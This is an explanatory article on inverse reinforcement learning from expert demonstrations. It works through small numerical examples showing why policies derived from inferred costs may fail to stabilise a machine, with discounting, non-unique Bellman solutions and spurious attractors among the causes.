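# Inverse reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations, and why the policies it infers may not converge

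## The inverse problem and three meanings of convergence

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent was trying to achieve from recordings of its behavior. The agent is usually a human expert, such as a taxi driver choosing roads or someone guiding a robot arm to a part on a bench. An engineer records the expert, assumes the expert was minimizing some unknown cost, and has a computer search for the cost that best explains the recordings. The computer then uses that cost to derive a policy, a rule that maps each state of a machine to an action, which the machine then follows. Control engineers call the same problem inverse optimal control, and they usually know the laws of motion beforehand.

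The expert in the recordings reaches the goal and stays there, but a machine that learns from them might not. Standard IRL chooses a cost function that explains the recorded behaviour. It does not check where the machine ends up when it starts somewhere the expert never went or runs for longer than the recordings last. How much this matters depends partly on the meaning of "convergence", a word the literature uses for several quite different things.

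In 1964, before inverse reinforcement learning had its name, Rudolf Kalman asked which performance indices make a given control law optimal, and he answered the question for linear systems with a single control input. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) begin their history of the field with his work. Russell (1998) brought the question to machine learning by posing it for learning agents in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then presented three algorithms. Two of them need the expert's whole policy, and the other needs only a finite set of recorded paths, which is nearly always what engineers have.

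### The forward problem

In the forward problem the engineer already has the cost and looks for the best behaviour. The system has a state x, say the position and speed of a robot arm, and at each step k a controller picks an action u, say a motor torque. The dynamics fix how the state moves on. Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write them in a form that fits many mechanical systems:

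x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + g(x(k)) u(k)

Here f gives the drift of the system when nobody acts, and g gives the effect of the action in each state. A stage cost l(x, u) is the penalty for being in state x and taking action u at one moment. (Much of the machine-learning literature works with a reward instead, which is the same thing with the sign flipped.) The best policy makes the following total as small as possible:

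l(x(0), u(0)) + γ l(x(1), u(1)) + γ² l(x(2), u(2)) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each later penalty a little more. With γ = 1 there is no discount and a penalty counts the same whenever it falls. The value function V(x) is the smallest achievable total from a starting state x. It also contains the policy, because the best action in state x is the one that minimises

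l(x, u) + γ V(f(x) + g(x) u),

that is, the penalty now plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads.

A system with one number for its state is enough to show all of this. Take

x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k), with stage cost 0.56x² + u² and no discount.

The goal is x = 0. Left alone, the system runs away from it, growing by 20 per cent a step, so somebody has to act. This is a small case of the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal control of a linear system with a quadratic cost, and the value function of such a problem has the form V(x) = Px². To find P, minimise 0.56x² + u² + P(1.2x + u)² over u. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −1.2P/(1 + P) · x, and putting that action back into the expression gives the Riccati equation, the consistency condition on P:

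P = 0.56 + 1.44P/(1 + P)

It has two solutions, 1.4 and −0.4. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so P = 1.4. The gain, the fixed number by which the policy multiplies the state, is then −1.2 × 1.4/2.4 = −0.7. Under the policy u = −0.7x, the next state is 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. Starting from 10, the state goes to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total cost is 1.4 × 10² = 140.

### What it means to reach the goal

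The closed loop is the system together with the policy that drives it, and in the example it halves the state at each step. Its goal is asymptotically stable, which means that two conditions hold. First, states that start near the goal must stay near it: for any distance d, however small, there is a distance δ such that every path starting within δ of the goal remains within d. Second, those states must tend to the goal over time. The first condition rules out a system that swings far away before coming back, which could endanger anyone standing next to the robot. Halving meets both conditions because the state after k steps is 0.5^k times the starting state, so it tends to the goal and is never further away than it began.

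The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop reaches the goal. In the example it is the whole number line, because the system is linear and the actuator is unlimited. If the motor cannot push harder than 1 in either direction, the region shrinks to the states strictly between −5 and 5. At x = 5 the drift carries the state to 6, and a full push only brings it back to 5. From 6 the state moves to 6.2, then 6.44, and never returns, even with a full push each time. No policy can reach the goal from a start outside the region.

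For systems too complicated to follow path by path, researchers usually use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path of the closed loop. Finding one proves stability without solving the equations of motion. In the example, the value function is a Lyapunov function. At state x it equals 1.4x², and one step later it equals 1.4 × (0.5x)² = 0.35x². The drop of 1.05x² is exactly the stage cost for that step, 0.56x² + 0.49x². The value is the total cost still to come, so without discounting it falls at each step by that step's cost.

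### The inverse problem

In the inverse problem, the engineer has the recordings, and perhaps the dynamics, and wants to find the cost the expert was minimising. In the example, the recorded states might be 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25. Anyone who knows the factor 1.2 can recover the actions from these states. The system would have drifted from 10 to 12 without any action, but it went to 5, so the first action was −7.

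In real recordings, people get distracted, their muscles are noisy, and no simple cost reproduces their actions exactly. The common fix is to model each action as the optimal one plus a random disturbance. Tesfazgi and colleagues write the observed action as π*(x) plus noise, where π* is the best policy for the hidden cost and the size of the noise may vary with the state x. They also assume that the task has a single target state, that the noise vanishes there, and that the noisy expert makes the target asymptotically stable, in the sense that the state tends to it with probability one.

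These are reasonable assumptions about a competent person reaching for an object, but they concern only the expert. The model assumes that the expert's policy converges, and a further argument is needed to show that a policy inferred from a few of the expert's paths also converges.

### The loop that finds a cost

Most IRL methods follow the same short loop, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. The program starts with a guess at the cost, nearly always either a weighted sum of features the engineer has chosen or a neural network. It solves the forward problem for that guess to get a policy. It then compares the policy's behaviour with the recordings, changes the weights to reduce the mismatch, and repeats.

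In the running example, suppose the engineer knows that the cost has the form qx² + u² and only q is missing. (Fixing the weight on u² at 1 loses nothing, since doubling both weights changes no action. Such ambiguity is harmless here and much less so in general.) The loop might go like this:

| Guess for q | P | Policy | State multiplies by | Sum of x² from a start at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | u = −0.79x | 0.41 | 119.8 |
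| 0.3 | 1.03 | u = −0.61x | 0.59 | 153.6 |
| 0.56 | 1.40 | u = −0.70x | 0.50 | 133.3 |

The expert's sum is 133.3. When q = 1, the learner gets home faster than the expert did, so the program lowers q. When q = 0.3, the learner takes longer than the expert, so the program raises q again. At q = 0.56, the learner's sum matches the expert's.

Solving the forward problem took one quadratic equation here. For a robot with many joints, it can take hours of simulated practice, and the basic method solves it from scratch for every guess at the reward. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a nested loop, with policy optimisation inside and reward updates outside, and gives the computing burden as the main reason people look for shortcuts. Its own shortcut is to alternate between improving the policy by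 one step and adjusting the reward by one step, so the current policy is never quite the best one for the current guess.

Methods differ most in how they compare learner and expert. In apprenticeship learning, an early approach that Gammelli and colleagues also cover, the program computes a discounted sum of each feature along the path and stops once the learner's expected totals are within a small distance ε of the expert's. If the true reward is any weighted sum of those features with a weight vector no longer than 1, the learner's total reward is then within ε of the expert's, even if the program has recovered the wrong weights. But the bound applies to a discounted sum, so a machine that drifts off course late in the run loses very little reward.

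### The standard measure of fit

The most widely used comparison comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many distributions over paths reproduce the expert's feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that expresses no preference among paths beyond what matching the totals requires. For deterministic dynamics it takes a simple form. In terms of cost, with weights θ,

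P(path | θ) = exp(−cost of the path under θ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ), the partition function, adds up the same exponential over every possible path so that the probabilities sum to one. Two paths of equal cost are equally likely, and a path that costs one unit more is less likely by a factor of about 2.7. The measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the sum over the recorded paths of log P(path | θ), and the program looks for the θ that makes it largest.

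Its gradient is the difference between the learner's expected feature totals and the expert's. Apart from the noise, this is the rule that changed q in the table. The learner's sum of x² was too small, so the weight on x² came down. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, a 2026 paper, still states the likelihood and the gradient in essentially the same form.

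The formula must be modified when the dynamics are random. Ziebart and colleagues assume that randomness in the transitions has only a limited effect on behaviour, and multiply it by the transition probabilities. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call that derivation heuristic and replace it with one that minimises a divergence between distributions. Zeng and colleagues work with actions rather than whole paths, maximising the discounted log-probability of the expert's actions under a policy that is optimal for the reward plus a bonus for randomness. They prove that when the reward is linear in the features, this problem and the maximum-entropy problem are duals of each other, with equal optimal values.

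Under the maximum-entropy likelihood, a policy can fail to converge even when the cost is exactly right. In the running example, over a long finite horizon, the model with the correct cost makes the action normally distributed around −0.7x with variance 1/4.8, or about 0.21. A machine that samples its actions from this distribution heads for the goal and then keeps fluctuating around it with a standard deviation of about 0.53, so it does not converge by the definition above. An engineer can run the average action instead and recover the halving. Tesfazgi and colleagues' model avoids this problem because it assumes that the noise fades at the target.

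A good likelihood score shows only that a model predicts well. Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving on a map of more than 300,000 road segments. For trips the model had not seen, it was given the start and the destination, and its most likely route shared 78.79 per cent of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.38 per cent for a baseline that picks the fastest route. But each destination was built into the model as an absorbing state, where the trip ends and costs stop, so every predicted route arrived and the experiment could not have shown a failure to reach the goal.

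### Why infer a cost at all

Behaviour cloning is a much simpler way to learn from demonstrations. It fits a function from states to actions without inferring a cost function. On the running example, it is a one-line regression and finds −0.7 immediately.

Ng and Russell's answer, quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy does. A shorter description tends to generalize better to new situations. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help it at a junction the expert never passed. A learner that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets the recordings don't include. The same advantage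 holds if the robot's body differs from the expert's, since the best actions change with the body but the aim may not.

Suppose the machine in the example gets a heavier load and its drift factor rises from 1.2 to 1.8. The copied policy u = −0.7x now multiplies the state by 1.1 at every step, so the state grows without bound. An engineer who kept the cost 0.56x² + u² can solve the Riccati equation again for the new factor. With the new gain of about −1.35, the state shrinks to 0.45 times its previous value at each step. The cost is therefore far more useful than the copied gain, provided the engineer knows that the factor has changed.

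Experiments also support inferring a cost. In *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) compared controllers from the two approaches on an inverted pendulum. They found that the controllers built on an inferred cost were more robust to shifts in the distribution of states and to errors in the model of the dynamics. They acknowledge that behaviour cloning also recovers the expert's policy with enough data. Its weakness is in states that the data do not cover. An inferred cost constrains the policy in those states too, though the constrained policy can still be wrong.

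### Three questions under one word

An IRL method described as convergent may converge in any of three senses, and whether it converges in one does not determine whether it converges in either of the others.

**Does the controlled state reach the goal?** In this sense, the machine's physical state converges over time under a fixed policy. Asymptotic stability and the region of attraction describe this kind of convergence. In the running example, any policy u = −cx with c between 0.2 and 2.2 brings the state to zero, which leaves a wide margin for error. In other systems, engineers may have to impose stability separately. Even for linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the easiest to analyse, *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) adds closed-loop stability to the optimisation as a separate constraint, alongside the condition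 that the expert's gain be optimal.

**Does training settle?** In this sense, convergence means that the algorithm's successive guesses settle during training. The loop in Gammelli and colleagues' textbook, which runs "while not converged", uses this meaning. Zeng and colleagues prove that their alternating updates approach a stationary point, where the gradient of the likelihood is zero, and they bound the number of updates this takes. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) prove a convergence rate for their optimisation algorithm in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*. The title refers to the convergence of the solver, though a reader could take it to mean the controller because the work is motivated by safety-critical systems. A training run that settles at a gain of −0.15 has converged in this sense, even though the machine it drives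 moves 5 per cent further from the goal at every step.

**Consistency** means that the estimated cost approaches the true cost as the data grow. It compares estimates from larger and larger sets of recordings, each after training is complete. Wang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for nonlinear systems with random disturbances. As the number of recorded paths grows and their polynomial approximation gets finer, the expert's behaviour comes arbitrarily close to optimal under the estimated cost. The weights approach the true ones if only one set of weights fits, up to scale. If several sets fit, the expert's policy can still be recovered, with an average squared error over the recorded states that tends to zero. The result applies to a discounted problem on a bounded set of states, and it doesn't guarantee where the closed loop goes after the recorded steps end.

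The table of guesses shows how loosely the questions hang together. At q = 1 the estimated cost is off by nearly a factor of two, and the machine reaches the goal anyway, faster than the expert. The opposite can happen too, where the estimate is perfect and the machine fails, if the true cost is one whose best policy does not stabilise the system. (The word even has a further use in this literature. Ziebart and colleagues discuss whether the partition function converges, which is about whether an infinite sum is finite.)

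### The claim under examination

The claim that IRL policies may not converge comes from *Stable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tesfazgi, Sprandl and colleagues, 2024). The abstract of the published version states that "the inferred control policies generally lack convergence guarantees" and that such guarantees are critical for safe deployment. Worded this way, the claim is about whether the controlled state converges.

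In the preprint abstract of the same paper, Tesfazgi and colleagues instead write that the IRL framework is computationally demanding and "generally lacks convergence guarantees". Because the subject is now the framework, someone who read only that abstract could fairly take this as a complaint about training. The introduction removes the doubt by stating that guarantees for inferred policies typically exist only in the linear-quadratic case, or where the designer builds in a stable solution by hand. In their 2021 paper, Tesfazgi and colleagues make the same criticism of most methods of the time, again referring to the inferred policies. So the published abstract looks like a clarification of what the group already meant. The criticism also motivates their remedy, a search restricted to control Lyapunov functions, so they had some reason to put the problem strongly.

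The word "generally" in the sentence leaves room for classes of problems where a guarantee exists, and the running example belongs to one of them. The sentence also claims only that a guarantee is lacking, not that the policies fail. A single system that diverges under the policy from a correctly inferred cost, using a standard method, would be enough to show that no general guarantee is possible. Finding out how often this happens to the robots, vehicles and services that people build with IRL would still require experiments and a record of use.

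## Proofs that an optimal policy can still diverge

Even if an engineer has an exact model of the machine and infers exactly the cost the expert was minimising, the machine may still diverge from the goal under the best policy for that cost. *Near-optimal control of discrete-time nonlinear systems with stability guarantees* (Granzotto, 2019) quotes Rudolf Kalman's complaint that engineers "tacitly and incorrectly" assume that a system under optimal control is stable. The complaint comes from Kalman's article on linear-quadratic control, which *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017) dates to 1960, four years before he posed the inverse problem.

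### When the optimal policy does stabilise

Without discounting, the value function always falls at each step by that step's cost, as it did in the running example. Writing x⁺ for the state that follows x under the best policy,

V(x⁺) − V(x) = −l(x, u).

Suppose the stage cost is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. Then V is positive away from the goal, because it includes at least the current stage cost, and it falls by that amount at every step until the machine reaches the goal, so V is a Lyapunov function. Summing these decreases along a path shows that the total stage cost cannot exceed V at the start. If V is finite there, the stage costs must shrink to zero, and if the stage cost also grows with distance from the goal, the state must converge to the goal. A machine that starts close to the goal also stays close, because V never rises.

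*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves the continuous-time version. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) proves a stronger result. Under a controllability condition, the state approaches the goal exponentially fast when there is no discount, the horizon is infinite and the model matches the real machine.

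The argument holds only if the value is finite. If the motor in the running example cannot push harder than 1, every policy starting from 6 has infinite total cost. Minimising the total cost cannot rank the policies from that start, and none of them reaches the goal anyway.

It also needs a cost that penalises being in the wrong state. Without the state term, the stage cost in the running example is u² alone. The optimal policy is then to apply no control, which gives a total cost of zero, and the state diverges, growing by 20 per cent a step, even with no discount and a perfect model. An inference program that gives some feature a weight of zero can produce a cost like this.

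Leaving something out of the cost is often harmless, though. A cost that penalises the position of a robot arm and ignores its speed will usually do, because an arm with the wrong speed soon has the wrong position. For linear systems Granzotto gives the condition as observability, which here means that any state other than the goal eventually shows up in the penalised quantities. de Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues (2024), in *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs*, use a version that covers nonlinear systems. It asks for a function W, never negative, such that for every state and action

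W(next state) − W(x) ≤ −α(distance from the goal) + l(x, u),

where α is zero at zero and grows without limit. A machine that stays away from the goal without paying would drive W down at every step, and W cannot go below zero. So it has to pay sooner or later.

### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ below 1, the value of x is the penalty now plus γ times the value of x⁺. Rearranging gives

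V(x⁺) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − l(x, u)] / γ.

The value V(x) falls only if the current penalty exceeds (1 − γ)V(x). When the current penalty is small and later penalties are large, V can rise under the optimal policy.

Take the running system again, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), with a lighter penalty on the state: 0.05x² + u². Minimising 0.05x² + u² + γP(1.2x + u)² over u, as before, leads to

P = 0.05 + 1.44γP/(1 + γP), and the state multiplies by 1.2/(1 + γP) at each step.

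| γ | P | State multiplies by | State after 20 steps from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.12 | 89 |

The switch happens when the multiplier is exactly 1, which requires γP = 0.2. The equation for P then gives P = 0.05 + 0.24 = 0.29, so γ = 0.2/0.29, or about 0.69. For smaller γ, the best policy pushes too weakly towards the goal to overcome the drift.

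The policy diverges because the discount makes divergence optimal, not because of numerical error or poor training. At γ = 0.5, the square of the state grows by a factor of about 1.24 per step while the weight on each penalty halves, so each discounted penalty is about 0.62 times the one before. The infinite sum is therefore finite. Starting from 10, it comes to 15.1, compared with 17.9 for doing nothing and 34.2 for the policy that is best without a discount, which does bring the state to zero. That policy has a higher total because its effort comes early, when penalties are barely discounted, and its benefit comes later, when they count for little.

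A change of variable shows how much stability is still guaranteed under discounting. In *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016) multiply the state and the action at step k by the square root of γᵏ. This removes the discount from the cost and multiplies both the drift and the effect of the action by √γ. The discounted problem for the real machine is therefore an undiscounted problem for a fictitious machine with extra damping. The usual argument proves that the optimal policy stabilises the damped machine. In the example with γ = 0.5, the damped drift factor is about 0.85, so the damped machine would come to rest without any control. For the real one-state machine, the argument only guarantees a multiplier smaller than 1/√γ, or about 1.41.

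*Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) includes a lemma that, under its assumptions, a linear policy has finite discounted cost if and only if the closed loop is stable after multiplication by √γ. De Brusse and colleagues give a nonlinear counterpart. If the stage cost along a path grows no faster than aᵏ, the discounted total is finite for every γ below 1/a, even when a is greater than 1. A finite cost from a solver is therefore very little evidence of where the machine goes.

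Discounting is still useful because it makes repeated updates of the value function converge quickly. Granzotto proves that when the stage cost lies between 0 and M, the error after n updates is at most γ^n M/(1 − γ). After eleven updates, this bound is about 0.001M at γ = 0.5 but about 90M at γ = 0.99, which is too large to be useful. He describes the choice of γ as a dilemma between fast convergence of the computation and stability of the machine.

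A discount also gives a finite cost to policies that do not stabilise, so a program can start from one of them. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) uses the discount mainly as a computational tool to find a stabilising policy. This is harmless as long as the final policy is checked against the real dynamics and not only the damped ones.

### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

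Gaitsgory and colleagues give a short proof that a discount factor γ close enough to 1 prevents divergence under fairly mild conditions. Suppose the value V(x) of every state x is at most C times the smallest stage cost possible in that state, and C is less than 1/(1 − γ). The stage cost is then at least V(x)/C, so each step under the optimal policy multiplies the value by at most (C − 1)/(Cγ), which is below 1. If such a C exists for the undiscounted problem, the same C works for every γ above 1 − 1/C, because discounting can only lower the value.

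This test is easy to apply because it needs only an upper bound on the value, not the optimal policy. It is also conservative, and a sharper version compares the value with the stage cost the optimal policy incurs, including its effort. Gaitsgory and colleagues tried both on a system with two states and two actions. Without any action, the first state doubles at each step, and the second doubles and has the first added to it. The stage cost weights every state and action equally. Both tests can also be applied to the running example with cost 0.05x² + u².

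| Way of establishing stability | Running example | Two-state system of Gaitsgory and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the value with the smallest possible stage cost | γ above 0.90 | γ above about 0.846 |
| Compare the value with the stage cost incurred | γ above 0.69 | γ from about 0.334 |
| Calculate the closed loop directly | γ above 0.69 | γ from about 0.312 |

In a narrow band between about 0.311 and 0.334, the value in the two-state system rises from some states, yet every path reaches the goal. A failed Lyapunov test therefore does not prove divergence, because the value function is only one of many candidates and another may pass.

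Both systems in the table have a single threshold, which might suggest that raising γ always makes a policy safer. It doesn't. Consider a machine whose error at each step is the last push plus twice the push before it:

e(k) = u(k−1) + 2u(k−2), with stage cost e² + 0.08u².

Its state consists of the two most recent pushes. If nobody acts, the error is gone after two steps, so this machine needs no controller at all. Now compute the optimal one. The current push u affects its own effort, the next error and everything after that. If v is the previous push, the part of the future cost that can still change has the form pv², where

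pv² = the minimum over u of γ(u + 2v)² + (0.08 + γp)u².

Write s for 0.08 + γp. The best push is −2γ/(γ + s) times the previous one, and p = 4γs/(γ + s). Successive pushes neither grow nor shrink in size when s = γ. In that case p = 2γ, and the definition of s becomes 2γ² − γ + 0.08 = 0, which has the solutions γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.4. Between those two values the optimal policy diverges:

| γ | Each push is the previous one times |
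|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.73 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 |
| 0.3 | −1.11 |
| 0.6 | −0.76 |
| 1 | −0.49 |

With γ near zero, future errors barely count and the controller does almost nothing, which is safe in this case. At 0.2, the next error counts enough for the controller to cancel it, which takes a larger push than the last, in the opposite direction. That push creates a bigger error two steps later, but the discount gives that error little weight. The later error counts enough to stop this only when γ is larger. An engineer who found the policy stable at 0.05 and raised γ to 0.2 for safety would make the machine diverge.

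For nonlinear systems the guarantees are usually weaker. *Stability of infinite-horizon optimal control with discounted cost* assumes conditions under which the undiscounted policy stabilises the system from every starting state, and shows that discounting preserves this stability "semiglobally and practically". This means that for any bounded set of starting states and any small region around the goal, some γ close enough to 1 will bring every path from the set into the region, though the system may then stay near the goal without reaching it. Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, develop the same approach and prove stronger forms of stability under stronger assumptions. De Brusse and colleagues prove full asymptotic stability for γ above a threshold, if (1 − γ) times an upper bound on the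 value stays below the function α in the condition on W.

Random disturbances weaken the result further. In *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) prove only that the state keeps returning to the neighbourhood of the goal, with high probability, until it eventually fails, and that the average time to failure increases as γ approaches 1. They borrow the example of a robot walking on rough ground, which keeps returning to the same postures until it eventually falls.

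### When this matters for an inferred cost

If the expert reaches the goal and its cost is recovered perfectly, a policy computed from that cost cannot diverge on the same machine, with the same discount factor and an exact solver, as long as the optimal policy is unique. The expert's policy is optimal for the recovered cost, so the computed policy is the expert's policy and reaches the goal too.

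But people infer costs largely to use them in other settings. Suppose an expert controls a machine with a drift factor of 1.05, and the expert's true cost is 0.05x² + u² with γ = 0.6. The expert's policy multiplies the state by 0.97 at each step, so the state shrinks slowly. Then a heavier load raises the machine's drift factor to 1.2. An engineer who recomputes the policy using the correct cost, γ and new dynamics gets a multiplier of 1.06, so the state diverges even though inferring a cost was meant to allow this kind of reuse.

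The discount factor can also change between inference and use. An engineer might infer the cost 0.05x² + u² from an expert who does not discount, and then use it in a reinforcement-learning program that discounts for speed. The expert's multiplier is 0.76, but at γ = 0.5 the program's policy has a multiplier of 1.12, as in the earlier table, so the state diverges.

Few people would choose γ = 0.5, and the examples so far may look contrived for that reason. In a one-state system where a unit of action moves the state by one unit, discounting at γ = 0.99 can cause divergence only if the weight on the squared state is below about 0.00003 times the weight on the squared action. That sounds like a safe margin, but it depends on the length of a step. Take a machine that updates its action 100 times a second:

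x(k+1) = 1.005x(k) + 0.01u(k), with stage cost 0.2x² + u².

The weights look ordinary, but each action moves the state by only a hundredth of its size, so the penalty for acting is large relative to the effect. Without a discount, the optimal policy roughly halves the error every second. At γ = 0.99, the error grows by about 6 per cent a second. A factor of 0.99 applied 100 times a second leaves a penalty one second away with only 37 per cent of its weight, which is too little to stop the error growing on this machine. So an engineer can't tell whether γ is high enough without knowing how fast the machine drifts and how often the controller acts.

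### Bellman equations with more than one solution

Even when the optimal policy stabilises the system, a program still has to find it. Many methods do this by solving the Bellman equation, which says that the value of each state equals the smallest achievable sum of the current penalty and the discounted value of the next state. For linear systems with quadratic penalties, this becomes the Riccati equation. The program starts with a guess at the value function, measures the difference between the two sides of the equation, and adjusts the guess to reduce it.

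With finitely many states and actions and a discount, the equation has exactly one solution. With continuous states there may be others. In the first version of the running example, with cost 0.56x² + u² and no discount, P = −0.4 solved the Riccati equation as well as P = 1.4, and it gives a very different policy:

| P | Policy | State multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | u = −0.7x | 0.5 |
| −0.4 | u = +0.8x | 2 |

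The wrong solution doubles the state at each step, moving the machine away from the goal. It satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, and only its negative sign shows that it is wrong. The current penalty is 0.56x² + 0.64x² = 1.2x², the value of the next state is −0.4 × (2x)² = −1.6x², and their sum is −0.4x², as the equation requires.

You et al. generalise this to n states, assuming that the actions can steer every state and that the cost reveals every state. They build a matrix whose 2n eigenvalues come in pairs λ and 1/λ, like the 0.5 and 2 above. Choosing n of its eigenvectors gives a candidate solution, and the resulting closed loop has the corresponding eigenvalues. The loop is stable only if all of these are smaller than 1 in magnitude, which is true for exactly one choice. There are "2n choose n" possible choices, so they conclude that the equation has at least that many solutions,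 which would be 2 for one state, 6 for two and 924 for six.

The count is too high for some systems, because the construction inverts a matrix formed from the chosen eigenvectors, and for some choices that matrix has no inverse. For example, two separate one-state systems with different dynamics have two solutions each, so treating them as a single two-state system gives 4 quadratic solutions, not 6. The correction doesn't change the conclusion that only one solution stabilises the system.

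You and colleagues tested whether this affects a learning program by training one on a continuous-time problem made of two identical one-state systems. The problem's exact solutions are known. One is stable, with P equal to 1 + √2 in each direction, one is unstable, with P equal to 1 − √2 in each direction, and the rest form a continuous ring of other unstable solutions. They fitted a neural network with three layers of 128 units to 10,000 states drawn evenly from a square around the goal, and trained it for 1,000 passes, until the mean squared error in the Bellman equation was below 0.0001. The network learned the unstable solution, up to an added constant, and the policy derived from it sent the state away from the goal.

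You et al. attribute the problem partly to the bad solutions vastly outnumbering the good one as n grows, but their experiments suggest that the starting weights matter more. With two common ways of initialising a network, training tended towards the unstable solution, while other ways led to other solutions. They suggest that the unstable solution was nearer to the initial weights, which is plausible, since 1 − √2 (about −0.4) is closer to zero than 1 + √2 (about 2.4).

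The result also depends on the training method. In the running example, an engineer could instead start from P = 0 and repeatedly substitute the current P into the right-hand side of the Riccati equation. This gives 0.56, 1.08, 1.31 and so on, tending to 1.4. Near the bad solution, −0.4, each substitution multiplies a small error by about 4, so the procedure moves away from it. A program that only minimises the difference between the two sides of the equation could return either solution, because the difference is zero at both.

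Fixing the value function V at a few places may not rule out the unstable solution. You et al. show that requiring V to equal 1 + √2 on the unit circle still allows the unstable solution plus 2√2, because adding a constant changes neither the undiscounted equation nor the policy. Requiring V = 0 at the goal allows both quadratic solutions.

Their remedy is a network whose output is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, whatever its weights. It takes the displacement from the goal as input, passes it through layers that map zero to zero, squares and sums the outputs, and adds a small multiple of the squared distance from the goal. If the resulting function solves the undiscounted equation exactly, and the stage cost is positive away from the goal, then it is a Lyapunov function and the policy stabilises the system.

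Experiments on nonlinear systems support this. You et al. trained ordinary and positive networks on a cart balancing a pole and on a planar drone with six states, using five random seeds each. Both kinds of network reduced the error in the Bellman equation, but only the positive ones reliably produced controllers that reached the goal. On the drone, the final policy's cost was 8.64, compared with 362.31 for an earlier method that changes the discount factor during training.

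The guarantee covers only exact solutions, though, and training produces approximate ones. It also requires that the designer know the goal beforehand and that the task be to come to rest there. You et al. note that it doesn't suit walking, where the aim is a repeating cycle. Discounting can also still cause divergence. With cost 0.05x² + u² and γ = 0.5, the two solutions of the running example are P = 0.15 and P = −0.66, with multipliers of 1.12 and 1.79. A positive network would correctly pick 0.15, but the machine would still diverge because the multiplier is above 1.

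### Costs that are lowest in the wrong place

The Lyapunov argument also relied on a stage cost that is lowest at the goal. A designer who writes the cost by hand can ensure this, but a cost fitted to recorded demonstrations may be lowest elsewhere unless someone adds the requirement.

In a linear system, a small shift in the minimum of the learned cost does limited damage. Suppose the learned cost in the running example is 0.56(x − 1)² + u², which has its minimum at x = 1, while the real goal is x = 0. Holding the machine at any x other than 0 takes a push of 0.2x at every step, so the total cost is infinite for every policy and the engineer has to minimise the average cost per step. The resting point with the lowest cost per step is x = 0.93, which minimises 0.56(x − 1)² + 0.04x². The policy that is optimal for the learned cost halves the machine's distance from 0.93 at each step, so the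 machine settles there instead of at the real goal.

If a learned cost has several local minima, the starting point can determine whether the machine reaches the goal. For example, suppose a machine stays put unless pushed, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), and its learned stage cost is u² plus a term that is 0 at the goal, x = 0, 0.2 at x = 4, and 20 everywhere else. At γ = 0.9, staying at 4 forever costs 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. Jumping from there to the goal costs 16.2, and stopping on the way costs more. So the optimal policy stays at 4, and it also brings the machine to 4 from every start between about 2.2 and 46. (From further out, the trip costs more than it saves, so the machine doesn't move.) This makes x = 4 a spurious attractor, even though the learned cost is lower at the real goal.

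In this case, raising γ above about 0.988 makes the accumulated penalty for staying outweigh the jump, so the machine goes to the goal. But if the two dips in the learned cost were swapped, with 0 at x = 4 and 0.2 at the goal, no discount factor would send the machine to the goal. Removing the discount would only make leaving the goal for x = 4 more favorable.

The positive network of You and colleagues doesn't remove this problem either. It forces the value function to be lowest at the goal but doesn't change the stage cost, so the Bellman equation may have no solution that the network can represent. Some methods avoid this conflict by building stability into the inference.

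Researchers have found spurious attractors in tests of learned controllers. These proofs provide no evidence of how often that happens, because each counterexample uses weights, dynamics and a discount factor chosen to make the policy fail. Estimating the frequency would require a sample of costs inferred from real recordings, along with the discount factors and machines people used them with.

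## Proofs about what demonstrations leave undetermined

The examples so far started from a particular learned cost and followed its best policy. An engineer with recordings has to choose that cost first, and many costs usually explain the same recordings equally well. These costs give the same policy on the recorded machine, but on a slightly different machine some give a policy that stabilises the state and others don't.

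### Costs that fit the same behaviour

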